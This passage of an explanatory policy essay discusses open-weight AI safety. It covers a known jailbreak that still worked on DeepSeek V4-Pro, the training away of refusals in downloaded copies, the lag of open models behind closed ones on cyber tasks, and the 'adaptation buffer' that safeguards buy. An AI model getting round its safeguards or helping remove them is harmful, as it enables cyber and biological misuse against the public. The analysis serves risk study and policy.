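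Somebody had already posted the quickest of the three attacks on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek V3.2. It worked on V4-Pro unchanged, and DeepSeek could have dealt with it before releasing the new model.

Struppek and colleagues ran their tests on DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could also have added a classifier or blocked the known attack. The attacks' success rates therefore reflect neglect as much as any limit on what open-weight developers can do. DeepSeek can still repair its own service, but no repair will reach the copies people have already downloaded, and the owners of those copies could train the refusals away anyway.

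Some measures still help after release. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests that a developer who finds a serious problem should stop offering the download, which slows the model's spread, and release a safer version so that people abandon the old one sooner. AISI rates two steps before release as more important: removing dangerous material from the training data, and letting auditors test the model with full access to its weights, including after harmful further training. Developers need to know before release how bad the worst version of a model could be, because they cannot repair it later.

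### Whether old copies matter

Most software becomes less important as it ages, and AI models might too. Someone planning a cyberattack in 2028 is unlikely to choose a model from 2026 if a better one is free. On this view, a single unpatchable release does limited damage, because newer open-weight models will soon make it irrelevant.

An old model can remain dangerous after better ones replace it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between keeping up with the best available model and reaching a fixed level of ability. Many kinds of harm require only a fixed level of ability. If a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus in 2026, its copies can give the same help in 2036, however far other models have advanced. Old models lose more of their value for hacking, but only if people fix the flaws those models can find, and the organisations still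 using NTLMv1 show that many don't.

A model can also become more useful after release without any change to its weights. The UK AI Security Institute improved the instructions and tools around one leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version matched the score of the previous best setup with about 13 per cent as much text.

Old copies also limit what a safer successor can achieve. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the new model was still much better at hacking than Kimi K3. If Moonshot had removed enough to make it worse at hacking than K3, honest users might have moved to the new model while attackers stayed with the old one. AISI's advice to replace a harmful model with a safer version works best when people choose a model for its general ability, which an attacker would not do.

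### How far behind open models are

The exposure at any time therefore depends mainly on the most capable open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. One requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

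Other estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, using a newer version of GLM. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at general ability and found a shorter lag.

| Estimate | What it covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
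| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

A lag in months can hide a large difference in ability when the best models improve suddenly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever recorded. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match them. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, still performed significantly below the newest leading models on preliminary cyber tests.

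When open models catch up, they are often much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. An attacker who waits five months may therefore pay about 98 per cent less and need little or no jailbreaking.

### The time that safeguards buy

If a dangerous ability will reach open-weight models anyway, safeguards on hosted models can only delay its misuse. The UK AI Security Institute argues that the delay is still worthwhile. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know about or expect an ability and when malicious people can practically use it. In that time, software companies can fix the flaws that new models find, and governments can prepare for attacks.

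Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that the cost of matching a given AI ability falls so quickly that a good home computer may be enough within a couple of years. Stopping the spread permanently would mean monitoring more and more people for less and less benefit. She thinks governments should use the delay before an ability spreads to make attacks less damaging, for example by helping power companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. They can lengthen the delay by slowing the open release of dangerous abilities or by forecasting them earlier.

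Mosca's inequality gives a rough test of whether the buffer is long enough, since society is ready only if it can adapt before open models catch up. AISI estimates that catching up takes four to seven months. The federal move away from DES took 124 months, 18 to 31 times as long. That comparison is too pessimistic for web browsers, which can install a security update within days, but it is about right for payment terminals and hospital equipment, and possibly for vaccine factories.

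The buffer also shrinks if people can jailbreak the hosted model in the meantime. If a safeguard fails on the first day, defenders have only any warning they got before launch. A safeguard that holds for seven months, with repairs along the way, may delay misuse for as long as any safeguard on a hosted model can, because attackers can then get similar help from an open model. Seven months is far shorter than anyone wanted DES to last, but the developer has to achieve it again with every more capable model.

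Toner doesn't expect the approach to work in every case. If several dangerous abilities arrive within a few years, governments may not be able to prepare for all of them. She also says someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer, because attackers would already have copies of those models.
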